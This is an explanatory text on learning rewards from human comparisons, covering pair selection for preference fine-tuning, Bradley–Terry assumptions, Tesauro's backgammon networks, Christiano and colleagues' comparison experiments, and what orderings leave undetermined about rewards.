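In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) chose pairs in which one answer was probably much better than the other. They generated answers to each prompt with 30 language models, used different rules to choose two of them, and had another language model judge which was better. They then trained the same model on each dataset with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model.

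Fine-tuning on random pairs raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.046. Two rules for finding pairs with large gaps raised it by 0.127 and 0.120, while choosing the most uncertain pairs raised it by 0.016. The large-gap rules matched or beat the alternatives with as little as a sixth of the labels. For training a reward model, the uncertainty rule did about as well as random pairs, so its poor result in fine-tuning doesn't mean its pairs were useless. A pair can help a reward model estimate scores without clearly showing the policy what to do differently.

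A large gap doesn't always help, however. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that first picks the prompts on which the model is least certain, then the pairs of answers with the largest estimated gap. The method gave no consistent improvement over random pairs and made each round of training about 20 times slower. Its main benefit was preventing some training runs of one small model from collapsing. The researchers tested only this method, on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

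The source of the answers may explain the difference. Oh and colleagues drew all the answers to each prompt from the model they were training, so the best and worst were probably similar. Melikidze and colleagues drew theirs from 30 models of very different ability, which gave the selection rule a wider range of quality to choose from. Neither group tested this explanation directly. Until someone does, random pairs are a sensible default when all the answers come from one model. They are also the default in the imitation software.

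Other recent methods differ in what they aim to learn. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, aim to find the best policy, even if the reward model stays inaccurate for other behaviour. Their algorithm draws two plausible versions of the environment and its rewards, works out the best policy for each, and asks a person to compare the results. It therefore asks only about behaviour that some plausible reward would favour. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) aims only to predict which of two answers people will prefer, not how strongly they will prefer it.

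Choosing each question after seeing the last answer is slow when many people are labelling at once, and Agnihotri and colleagues note that companies usually collect preferences in fixed batches. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) chooses a whole batch of informative pairs together, so that people can answer them in parallel. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) replaces the ensemble with a single network and tracks uncertainty along only a few directions in its weights. For robots, *CRED* (2026) also designs the environment for the clips, because two reward functions may lead to the same behaviour in one room and different behaviour in another.

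### What the method assumes about comparisons

Better questions can't fix a wrong account of how people answer them. Fitting rewards with the Bradley–Terry model relies on four assumptions.

1. A hidden score exists. Each clip has a single number attached to it, and people tend to choose the clip with the higher number. Someone who usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has no such scores.

2. The score adds up over the clip. Christiano and colleagues used a plain sum without discounting, so the order of events makes no difference. A robot that stumbles and then recovers gets the same score as one that walks well and then stumbles, provided the individual steps are the same. Many people would prefer the recovery.

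3. Errors follow a known curve. A gap of 1 must mean a 73% chance of winning for every pair of clips, whether they are easy or hard to tell apart. Wilson and colleagues used a curve based on the normal distribution instead. For moderate gaps the choice hardly matters: in the example with A, B and C, their curve would predict that A beats C 89% of the time instead of 88%. It matters more for large gaps. If six clips formed a chain in which each beat the next 73% of the time, the last would beat the first about once in 145 comparisons under Bradley–Terry, and about once in 900 under the normal curve.

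4. All raters share one score. The learner pools everyone's answers as if they came from the same person. If half the raters strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the votes split evenly and the model gives both clips the same score, as it would if nobody cared. Liu and colleagues describe extensions that estimate how reliable each rater is. A reliability estimate can account for carelessness, but raters who want different things need separate scores.

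## Where both have been tried, which learned better?

Neither method has done better everywhere. In backgammon, TD learning from the results of games beat training on an expert's choices. On simulated robots, training on a few hundred comparisons did nearly as well as training on the true reward, and on Atari games the results were mixed. Several of these experiments changed something besides the feedback, such as the amount of data, so the scores alone can't show which method learned better.

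### An expert's choices in backgammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice to race their pieces around a board. The first to take all their pieces off wins. Players can build blockades and can hit an opponent's lone piece, which sends it to the far end of the board. A roll typically allows about 20 legal moves.

The first neural networks for backgammon learned to give each move a score. In *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, Tesauro and Sejnowski trained them on positions that a human expert had evaluated. Tesauro later came to think that experts shouldn't be asked for scores, and gave two reasons in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1988). Scoring every legal move would take an expert far too long, because the network also needs to see the many bad moves that no expert would bother to consider. He also argued that experts don't think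 in scores, but look at the options and pick one.

He therefore recorded his choices in 400 games in which he played both sides. If he chose one of 20 legal moves, the network learned that the resulting position was better than each of the 19 alternatives.

A network that compares two positions can be inconsistent. It might prefer A when A is on the left and B when B is on the left, or it might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as people sometimes do. Tesauro prevented both problems by building the network from two mirrored halves, each of which reduces one position to a single number. The halves have the same weights, except that one half's number is added and the other's is subtracted. Swapping the positions therefore exactly reverses the result, and scoring each position with a single number rules out cycles. If the output follows the usual S-shaped curve, this is the Bradley–Terry formula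 with board positions in place of clips. To choose a move, the program needs only one half, which scores each legal move.

Tesauro compared these networks with ones he had trained on the same games using the older scoring method. The table gives the share of test positions in which each network picked the move he had chosen.

| **Type of position** | **Scoring method** | **Comparison method** |
|---|---|---|
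| Player taking pieces off the board | 82% | 83% |
| Player bringing pieces home | 54% | 60% |
| Opponent taking pieces off the board | 56% | 54% |
| Opponent bringing pieces home | 60% | 66% |
| All other positions | 58% | 65% |

The last row matters most because it covers the largest and hardest group of positions. The comparison network played better than the scoring network, with about 300 weights instead of 8,000. It won 64% of games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems, up from 59%, and about 42% against Tesauro himself, up from an estimated 35%. The scoring networks had made an atrocious blunder in about every second game, while the comparison networks' mistakes were rarer and less severe.

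Some of these differences are small for the amount of testing. Each row of the table is based on 200 positions, so the gain from 58% to 65% is 14 positions. The scoring networks played only 100 games against Tesauro, so the standard error is about five percentage points. The inputs also differed. The scoring network received 651 numbers that described the move partly in expert terms, while the comparison network received 289 that described only the resulting position. The records of the 400 games contained Tesauro's chosen moves but no scores, so the test is better evidence about how to learn from an expert's choices than about how well an expert could score moves.

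Tesauro's next program, Neurogammon, won the backgammon tournament at the 1989 Computer Olympiad with five wins and no losses. In *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (1989), he attributes its skill to training on "expert data sets", and in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) he mentions a database of recorded expert games. Neurogammon probably learned from comparisons, at least for choosing moves, since Tesauro had introduced the method the year before and was still using it three years later, but neither description confirms this.

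### Learning from games against itself

In 1992, Tesauro ran a more direct test by training identical networks in two ways. Some learned from an expert's preferred moves. He specifies the comparison method only for the simplest of his three tasks, but uses the label "expert preferences" for all three. The other networks learned by TD(λ), with λ = 0.7, from games in which the network chose the moves for both sides. They started with random weights and were given only the rules. They were rewarded only at the end of each game, based on who had won and whether the win counted double.

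When Tesauro limited the task to taking the last pieces off the board, the TD networks caught up with the expert-trained ones as he added hidden (internal) units, which let a network represent more complicated functions. In races across the whole board, the TD networks were almost as good as the expert-trained ones.

For the full game, the expert-trained networks picked the expert's move more often on 500 test positions, but the TD networks were stronger in play. The best TD network won 66.2% of 10,000 games against Gammontool, while the best expert-trained network won 59.4%. Tesauro estimated that a human beginner would win about 40% of games against it and an expert about 75%. When the two networks played each other 10,000 times, the TD network won 55%.

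Playing strength is the better measure, because the test positions rewarded a network for copying the expert's habits, including arbitrary or mistaken ones. Copying also hurt the expert-trained networks during play, because the patient, blocking style they imitated often led to complicated positions that they couldn't evaluate. The TD networks tended to run and hit instead, and they had learned to handle the positions that this style produced.

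This doesn't show that numbers are better than orderings. The expert-trained networks learned from a little over 15,000 positions. The best TD network played 200,000 games of about 50 to 60 moves each, or at least ten million positions. No expert could have labelled that many. The TD networks also learned from the actual results of games, while the others could only learn what the expert believed. Both advantages come from having a game that a computer can easily play and score, so a robot working in a kitchen might have neither.

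The experiment also provides little evidence that bootstrapping was responsible. When Tesauro varied λ in the simplest endgame, the best performance barely changed, and learning was faster at high values, which rely less on bootstrapping.

### From parity to TD-Gammon

The best TD network had 40 hidden units, and its only input was the number of pieces at each location on the board. It tied with Neurogammon over 10,000 games, though Neurogammon also had hand-designed features describing concepts that experts use. Tesauro then gave the TD networks those same features to produce TD-Gammon, which he reports greatly surpassed Neurogammon and every other earlier program. This was a fairer test of the training than the tie, because both programs had the same features.

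In 1991, the first version of TD-Gammon played 51 games against three leading players and lost by 13 points in total, about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. The later versions also searched further ahead before each move, so training alone doesn't account for their results.

TD-Gammon also showed a limit of learning from experts. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls, such as 2-1, by moving a piece to an exposed spot, hoping to build a strong point there. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured splitting the two pieces furthest from home instead. A few top players tried this and won tournaments with it, and within a few years the old move had almost vanished from competition. A network trained on experts' choices in the 1980s would have learned the old move, and more data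 from the same experts would only have reinforced it.

### Why inaccurate values can still pick good moves

TD-Gammon's estimates of a position's value were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, where an ordinary win is worth one point. Two strong moves often differ by less than that, so the network should have played badly.

Tesauro explains that the network's errors were correlated. All the legal moves start from the same position and change it only slightly, so the resulting boards are very similar and the network makes nearly the same error on each. If two moves are really worth 0.30 and 0.28, and the network overestimates both by about 0.10, it values them at about 0.40 and 0.38 and still picks the better one. With independent errors, it would often have picked the worse one.

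TD learning had therefore produced a good ranking without being trained to rank, as comparison training is. But errors in the values don't cancel when a decision depends on the value itself. In backgammon, a player can offer to double the stakes, and the right time to do so depends on how likely a win is. TD-Gammon made this decision by putting its values into a formula, and doubling was one of the few areas where Robertie still found errors, though minor ones.

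### Was backgammon unusually easy?

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, argued that TD learning deserved less of the credit. They trained a similar network by hill-climbing, starting with all 3,980 weights at zero. At each step they added random noise to the current champion's weights to make a challenger, which played the champion. At first the challenger had to win three games out of four. If it did, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

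Pollack and Blair's method has no value estimates, TD errors or bootstrapping. It learns only from which of two players did better, and game results decide this rather than a person. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best score they reported was about 45%, which they believed roughly equalled the performance of Tesauro's 1992 networks.

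They thought backgammon itself explained much of the success. The dice force a learner to see a wide range of positions, and a network that plays itself always has an opponent of the right strength. They also estimated that a player's chance of winning usually stays between 15% and 85% until the two sides' pieces have passed each other, so nearly every move can still affect the result. In many other tasks, an early mistake makes the rest of the episode useless for learning.

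Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, replied by testing his old networks against Pubeval. Networks with 10, 20 and 40 hidden units won 50.7%, 55.7% and 60.2% of games. The 20-unit network was the closest match to Pollack and Blair's, which won 40–45%. He estimated that its lead over theirs was worth 400 to 550 points on the rating scale for human players, at least as much as the gap between an average player and a world-class one.

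He also suggested that hill-climbing had stopped improving because its network had not learned how facts about the board interact. Pubeval judges a position by a weighted sum of simple facts about the board, so a network that can also represent their interactions should be able to beat it. When Tesauro repeated the experiment, his best network won only 41% of its games, and its weights were still so small that it was effectively computing a weighted sum too.

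Tesauro's figures refute the claim that the two methods reached similar strength, but Pollack and Blair never said that hill-climbing was as good in general. Their argument that backgammon itself helps the learner is better supported. Tesauro argued in 1995 that the dice helped because they make the network explore, ensure that games end, and make the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. He expected chess and Go to be harder for this kind of learner. TD learning's win over expert preferences in backgammon is therefore weak evidence about tasks without these properties.

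### The true reward against a few thousand comparisons

Christiano and colleagues compared learners that observed the task's true reward with nearly identical ones that inferred rewards from comparisons, and measured both by the true reward.

On Atari, the learner with the true reward received far more feedback than the one trained on human comparisons. It observed a reward at each of 50 million steps, while people made 5,500 comparisons. Each comparison involved two clips of 25 steps, so people judged at most 275,000 steps, or about 0.5% as many. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

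On eight simulated robot tasks, a learner trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, though its training was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, it did slightly better than the learner trained on the true reward.

This is surprising because the program's answers contained no information beyond the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the inferred reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. The same thing happened in the corridor, where fitting one comparison gave going right from B an inferred reward of 0.5, although its true reward was 0. The reward model had already assigned some of the credit to an earlier step, which the critic normally does.

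People's answers were between half as useful and just as useful as the program's on most of the robot tasks. On the Ant, a four-legged robot, they were more useful, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but the bonus didn't help as much.

The Atari results varied more:

- On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 comparisons from the program matched or nearly matched the true score.
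- On Seaquest and Qbert, the program's comparisons eventually led to similar performance, but more slowly. With human comparisons, the Qbert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.
- On Space Invaders and Breakout, the agent improved a lot but never matched the one trained on the true score.
- On Enduro, a driving game, human comparisons beat the true score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns anything, but people rewarded it for getting closer.

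On most of the games, human answers worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. Often they worked about as well as 40% fewer answers from the program. Christiano and colleagues mention labelling mistakes, disagreements between contractors and uneven rates of labelling as possible reasons.

The Enduro result also depended on the learning algorithm. Deep Q-learning from the true score did about as well as the agent trained on human comparisons, so the comparisons only made up for a weakness in the actor-critic algorithm. The results from human comparisons are all less certain, because each comes from a single training run, while the other results are averages of three or five runs.

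These experiments test the feedback, not bootstrapping. On Atari, both agents added up five rewards before relying on the critic's estimate, so any help or harm from bootstrapping was probably similar for both.

Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, given in less than an hour.

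### Comparisons against exact totals

Comparisons can work well because they are easier for people to give or because they are easier for a learner to fit. To test the second explanation alone, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparisons with the true total reward of each clip, reported by a program. They trained the reward model to predict this total by minimising the squared error.

On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though they carried less information. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the widely varying scale of the rewards. A prediction that is 10% too low gives a squared error of 100 on a clip whose rewards total 100, but only 1 on a clip whose rewards total 10. Clips with the largest totals therefore dominate the fit, which may miss the small differences that a learner needs early in training.

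On Atari, they had limited each reward to between −1 and 1, which removes most of this problem. Comparisons and totals then gave noticeably different results on individual games, but neither was consistently better. That supports their explanation and suggests that rescaling the totals or changing the loss might also have closed the gap on the robots.

The result applies to projects that collect numerical scores for clips and train a model to predict them. It is not evidence against TD learning from observed rewards, because a TD learner that receives the true reward has no reward model to fit.

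### Ratings, comparisons and other kinds of feedback

More recent experiments compare several kinds of feedback under the same conditions. The broadest is by Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They used ten simulated environments, including walking robots and highway driving, and generated six kinds of feedback from the true reward:

- ratings of a clip from 1 to 10
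- comparisons of two clips
- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections, which replace a clip with a better one
- descriptions, which give a number to a group of similar steps
- descriptive preferences, which say which of two such groups is better.

For each kind of feedback, Metz and colleagues fitted a reward model and trained a policy on it with the same standard algorithm. They repeated this with five datasets, each containing 10,000 clips of 50 steps or 10,000 groups of similar steps.

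Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, although demonstrations did best on a swimming robot. Descriptions give numbers to kinds of steps, and descriptive preferences order them, so what the feedback was about seems to have mattered more than whether it was a number or an ordering. A rating or a comparison covers a whole clip, so the learner has to work out which steps deserved the credit.

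In their robot tests, Christiano and colleagues had found single steps much less useful than clips, which seems to suggest the opposite. But they used only 700 labels, and their steps came from the learner's own behaviour rather than from groups chosen to cover the whole dataset. Descriptions would also be much harder to get from people than from a program that knows each group's average reward. A person would have to rate thousands of combinations of joint angles and motor forces.

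Metz and colleagues also found that a reward model's agreement with the true reward poorly predicted how well the policy would perform. On the Ant robot, some reward models agreed closely with the true reward but produced mediocre policies. On a simulated humanoid, the agreement was lower, yet some policies came close to expert performance.

Theory can only partly predict which kind of feedback will work better. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons narrow down the possible rewards more than demonstrations or corrections do. A demonstration shows only that one behaviour is at least as good as others from the same starting point, while a comparison can also rank behaviours that start in different places. But the proof assumes perfect answers to every possible comparison. With limited data, demonstrations still led to better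 policies on the swimming robot.

Simulated ratings also lack the inconsistency of human ratings, which is the main objection to using ratings. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated the behaviour of a simulated robot arm, and they often gave different ratings to behaviours with similar true returns. Policies trained on their ratings were still only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ones. Inconsistent ratings can therefore be useful, but the experiment compared two methods of learning from ratings, so it doesn't show whether comparisons by the same people would have taught the robot more.

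To test ratings against comparisons fairly, researchers also have to decide what to hold equal. The experiments in *MAVRL* (2026) use the same number of ratings and comparisons, 64 of each in small grid worlds and 256 of each in larger control tasks. But a person has to watch two clips to compare them and only one to give a rating, so the same number of comparisons may take longer.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares two ways of teaching simulated robots, with equal time for each. Expert users either compared two behaviours at a time or used an interface that let them explore many behaviours and compare whole groups. Policies trained with the group interface earned an average true reward of 1,043, against 648 for the pairwise interface. Users found the pairwise interface easier, but the group interface produced the better policy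 in seven of ten sessions. If the two were equally good, the group interface would still win at least seven of ten sessions about 17% of the time, so the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

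## What does an ordering leave open that a reward number settles?

In the robot experiments, a learner trained on the choices of a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward did about as well as one trained on the true reward itself. But even perfectly consistent choices aren't enough for every task, because they show which of two outcomes is better but not by how much. The learner needs the size of the difference whenever an action can have more than one outcome.

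### A sure thing or a gamble

Suppose outcome A always beats B, and B always beats C. The learner can take B for certain, or choose an action that leads to A or C with equal probability. Any scores that put A above B and B above C fit the comparisons, but which choice is better depends on the scores used.

| **Scores for A, B and C** | **Value of B** | **Value of the gamble** | **Better choice** |
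|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 10, 1, 0 | 1 | 5 | The gamble |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 1.9 | 1 | B |

Asking the person again doesn't help, because they would give the same answers. A TD learner doesn't have this problem, because it observes the rewards. If the rewards are 10, 1 and 0, it receives 10 about half the times it gambles and 0 the other half, so its estimate for the gamble settles around 5.

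In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin use an example of this kind to prove that perfectly consistent comparisons can leave the best policy undetermined. Scores of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit the same answers as scores of 1, 0 and −0.5. B is worth 0 under both sets of scores, while the even gamble is worth −0.25 under the first and 0.25 under the second.

If the result of every action is certain and the person compares complete episodes, the ordering is enough, because the best policy is the one that produces the top episode. If the person compares shorter clips, the ordering may not be enough. Suppose a robot can leave a building by a direct route, which is a single step with a reward of −3, or by a detour of two steps with equal rewards. Comparisons of one-step clips can show that each detour step is better than the direct step. That is true whether the detour steps have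 rewards of −1 each, which makes the detour the better route, or −2 each, which makes it the worse one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows how to construct such cases for clips of any fixed length.

Comparing policies instead of outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the learner repeatedly runs two policies once each and asks which run was better. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one policy earns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, while the other always earns 0.01. The first policy earns ten times as much on average but loses 90% of the comparisons.

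Three policies can even beat each other in a circle, as Xu and colleagues show with these numbers:

| **Policy** | **What it earns** | **Average** |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 with probability 20%, otherwise 0.01 | 0.208 |
| Y | always 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Z | 0.5 with probability 60%, otherwise 0 | 0.3 |

Y beats X in 80% of comparisons, Z beats Y in 60%, and X beats Z in 52%. Every single answer follows the true reward, yet no policy beats both of the others. (People whose own preferences run in a circle are a separate problem.)

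### Mistakes show how strong a preference is

A person who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't. If people misjudge a pair more often when the two options are close in value, their error rate shows how close the options are.

Suppose people prefer A to B 88% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gaps are about 2 and 1, so the scores can be set at 3, 1 and 0. A 50/50 gamble between A and C is then worth 1.5, which is better than B. If the percentages were swapped, the scores would be 3, 2 and 0, and B would be better than the gamble. Someone who never made a mistake would always choose A over B and B over C in both cases, so their answers wouldn't show whether the gamble was better than B.

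Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that unlimited noisy comparisons of this kind narrow down the reward more than unlimited perfect ones. The result depends on the kind of noise. If a person pressed the wrong button 10% of the time for every pair of clips, their choices would reveal only the ordering.

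The learner also has to know the curve that links the gap between two outcomes' scores to how often one beats the other. Wang, Liu and Jin prove this with three outcomes, where A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 90.3% of the time. The Bradley–Terry curve fits all three percentages with scores of 0.847, 0 and −1.386 for A, B and C. A curve made of straight lines fits them equally well with scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

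Suppose the learner can take B or accept a 61% chance of A and a 39% chance of C. The gamble is worth about −0.024 with the Bradley–Terry scores and 0.005 with the other scores, so the better action depends on the curve. (The paper swaps the two probabilities, which would make B better under both curves.) No amount of further data could show which curve is right, because both predict every comparison exactly.

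In this example, the wrong choice loses only about 1% of the difference between A and C. The choice of curve matters more when one preference is much stronger than the other. If A beats B 99.9% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, gambling is better once the chance of A exceeds about 13% under the Bradley–Terry curve, or about 17% under a curve based on the normal distribution.

*Sign-SZPO* (2025) avoids the curve by not trying to recover the rewards. Its algorithm estimates only which of two policies has the higher value, then adjusts the policy toward the better one. It still needs comparisons that reveal which policy is better on average, and a simple majority over single runs can get this wrong, as in the circle of X, Y and Z.

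### When consistency is a poor measure of strength

Even the right curve can give misleading rewards if people's consistency depends on how obvious a difference is rather than how much it matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements to a language model's answers. One fixes an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone would prefer the improved answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the improvements as equally important.

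This matters even if a model always gives the same answer to a given prompt, because it has to answer many prompts and training may improve some answers at the expense of others. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model fixes a medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two prompts out of three. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only such wins and losses can always pick the better model. They add that preference datasets usually contain one judgement of each pair, so the learner has to use similar pairs to estimate how often people would choose each answer.

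Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five labellers, who said the task took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on the choices. We would expect some advantage, since the model trained on amounts was also tested on amounts. The labellers also didn't have to pay, so the amounts they stated may not be what they would really have paid.

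Inattention causes a similar problem. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a choice as a mixture of real preference, attention and a default tendency, such as picking the longer answer. A 73% majority could reflect a reward gap of 1 that people gave their full attention, or a gap of 2 that they gave half as much. With suitable defaults, any set of rewards can explain the data. More comparisons or a larger reward model can't tell these explanations apart without an assumption about attention and defaults.

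### The missing zero

Comparisons also leave the zero point of the reward open. If the robot in the corridor gets −1 for every step until it leaves, its best policy is to take the shortest way out. If it gets +1 for every step instead, its best policy is to stay forever, because it stops getting rewards when it leaves.

You can't tell these rewards apart by comparing clips of equal length. Going from −1 to +1 adds 2 to the reward for every step, so the score of every two-step clip rises by 4. The difference in score between any two clips stays the same, and so does the predicted chance of preferring one of them. Knox and colleagues point out that the learner's choice between such rewards is therefore arbitrary. In their grid worlds, where episodes could end at different times, the standard method performed catastrophically without a fix, with both simulated and human preferences.

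*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one fix, which is to continue each episode after its end with steps that earn exactly 0. Suppose a person compares two clips that start in square C. In one, the robot leaves and then rests for one 0-reward step, and in the other, it goes to B and back. If every other step earns −1, the clips score −1 and −2, so the person should usually prefer leaving, whereas if every other step earns +1, they score 1 and 2, so the person should usually prefer staying. A learner can therefore use the comparison to distinguish the two rewards.

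Another solution is to make all episodes equally long, as Christiano and colleagues did. Adding a constant to every reward then raises every episode's return by the same amount, so it can't change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues suspect that this practice is common partly because the standard method does so badly without it.

People can also supply the zero directly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) combines comparisons with judgements of whether an answer clears a fixed standard of quality. Its reward model estimates both an average score and a spread for each answer. One standard isn't enough to determine both, because an average slightly above the standard with a small spread can give the same chance of clearing it as a higher average with a larger spread. The paper proves that two standards are enough.

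Comparisons may leave more than one constant undetermined. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores are comparable only between items connected by a chain of similar comparisons. If people compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, the learner could add 10 to the score of every poem without contradicting any comparison.

Comparisons of one-step clips give no information about the discount factor γ, because discounting applies only to later steps. Whether to take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 five steps later depends on γ, so a learner that has seen only one-step clips must get γ from another source.

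### Which changes to the reward are harmless?

The learner doesn't need to recover the true reward exactly. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no decision. A less obvious harmless change is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

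*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains why this is safe. When the learner adds up an episode's discounted rewards, the potential it gains on entering a state cancels the potential it loses on leaving. Suppose the robot goes from B to C and then to the exit, where γ is 0.9 and the exit has a potential of 0. The first step adds 0.9Φ(C) − Φ(B). The second adds −Φ(C), discounted to −0.9Φ(C). The total change is −Φ(B), and any other route from B to the exit gives the same total. The policy can't affect where the episode starts, so it can't affect this amount.

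Potential shaping can change a reward substantially. Suppose each square's potential is its value under "always go right", which is 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. Every step to the right then earns 0, including the step out. A step to the left earns −0.081 from A, −0.171 from B and −0.19 from C. The best policy is still to go right every time. The new rewards are the advantages of each action under that policy, so the robot no longer has to look ahead.

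*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) states that in tasks that end, the final state must have a potential of 0. This explains why adding a constant is sometimes harmless. In a task that never ends, a potential of −10 everywhere adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 to every step, so adding 1 is potential shaping. In the corridor, the exit's potential has to stay at 0, so the same shaping adds 10 to the final step. This 10 makes up for the later 1s the robot loses by leaving. Adding only 1 to the final step leaves out most of that compensation, so it can make the robot stay.

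*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and changes that keep the average reward of each action the same in each state. An example of the last kind is replacing a coin toss's reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails with 0.5 for either. More changes are allowed if only the best policy has to stay the same. For example, the designer of the corridor could penalize the robot by 100 for every step to the left without changing its best policy.

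Together, the results of Skalse and colleagues and Knox and colleagues show which kinds of feedback leave open only harmless changes to the reward. The table assumes unlimited data and a known discount factor, and ignores steps the learner can never take. "Noisy" refers to noise that follows the Bradley–Terry model.

| **Feedback** | **What it leaves open** | **Enough to find the best policy?** |
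|---|---|---|
| The reward for every step | Nothing | Yes |
| The total for every complete episode | Potential shaping, with a potential of 0 at every starting state | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | Potential shaping, with the same potential at every starting state | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of equally long clips that stop when the episode ends | At least a constant added to every step | Not always, if episodes vary in length |
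| Perfectly consistent comparisons | How strong the preferences are | Not always, if actions have uncertain results |

Skalse and colleagues also prove that noisy comparisons of all possible clips determine the reward exactly. The missing zero isn't a problem here because their proof allows comparisons between clips of any length, even a one-step clip and an empty one. Preferring the empty clip indicates that the step's reward is negative. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons can also recover the best policy in the last two cases if people judge the decisions in a clip instead of its rewards.

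### Why TD learning can't use comparisons directly

The temporal-difference update requires a numerical reward. Xu and colleagues point out that comparisons can't provide an unbiased estimate of Q, even when the learner stores every value in a table, because adding any constant to a reward leaves it equally consistent with the comparisons. They conclude that Q-learning and similar methods generally can't be applied to comparisons.

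Their alternative works backwards from the last step of the task, without ever estimating a value. In each state, the learner tries two actions, follows each with the best policy it has found for the remaining steps, and receives a judgment of which run was better. It repeats this with different pairs until it has found the best action, then moves to the step before. Each state is therefore a *dueling bandit* problem, in which the learner must find the best of several options through comparisons alone.

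To compare actions in a state, the learner first has to reach it. Without a simulator that can start from any state, the algorithm uses observed rewards for this step only. It sets its own reward, 1 for reaching the chosen state and 0 for everything else, and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a way there.

With H steps per episode, S states, A actions and a permitted error of ε, the algorithm needs about H²SA/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Any algorithm needs at least about SA/ε². The algorithm's guarantee assumes that a run of a better policy beats a run of a worse one with probability above one half, and that the excess over one half is at least proportional to the difference in value. Policies X and Z violate this assumption because Z is better but usually loses. The assumption holds if the probability of winning rises linearly with the difference in reward, or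 if each action always has the same result in a given state and people are equally reliable on every pair.

### Turning comparisons back into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin reply that existing algorithms can be used after all, if something supplies them with approximate rewards. They call their solution the Preference-to-Reward interface. It sits between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the person, and begins with a list of all the reward functions that might be true. It also records one run of a random policy to use as a reference. Whenever the algorithm needs a reward for a new run, the interface works as follows:

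1. It checks whether the reward functions still on the list roughly agree on how much better or worse the new run is than the reference.
2. If they agree, it returns that difference as the reward, without asking anyone.
3. If they disagree, it asks for the same comparison between the new run and the reference many times, and averages the answers.
4. It converts the average into a gap. Under Bradley–Terry, 73 wins out of 100 would give a reward of about 1.
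5. It returns this reward and removes from the list any reward functions that fit the measured gaps badly.

Every reward is measured relative to the same reference run, so the rewards are known only up to an additive constant. This is harmless because every episode has the same length and gets a single reward.

The algorithm needs no more experience of the environment than it would with observed rewards. The number of human answers is at most proportional to

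d² / (α²g²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d measures how complicated the possible reward functions are, roughly by how many surprises the learner can meet before it knows the right one. The algorithm can tolerate errors of up to g in the rewards, and α is the lowest slope of the curve that links gaps to percentages. The number of answers doesn't grow with the number of episodes, because the interface stops asking once the remaining reward functions agree.

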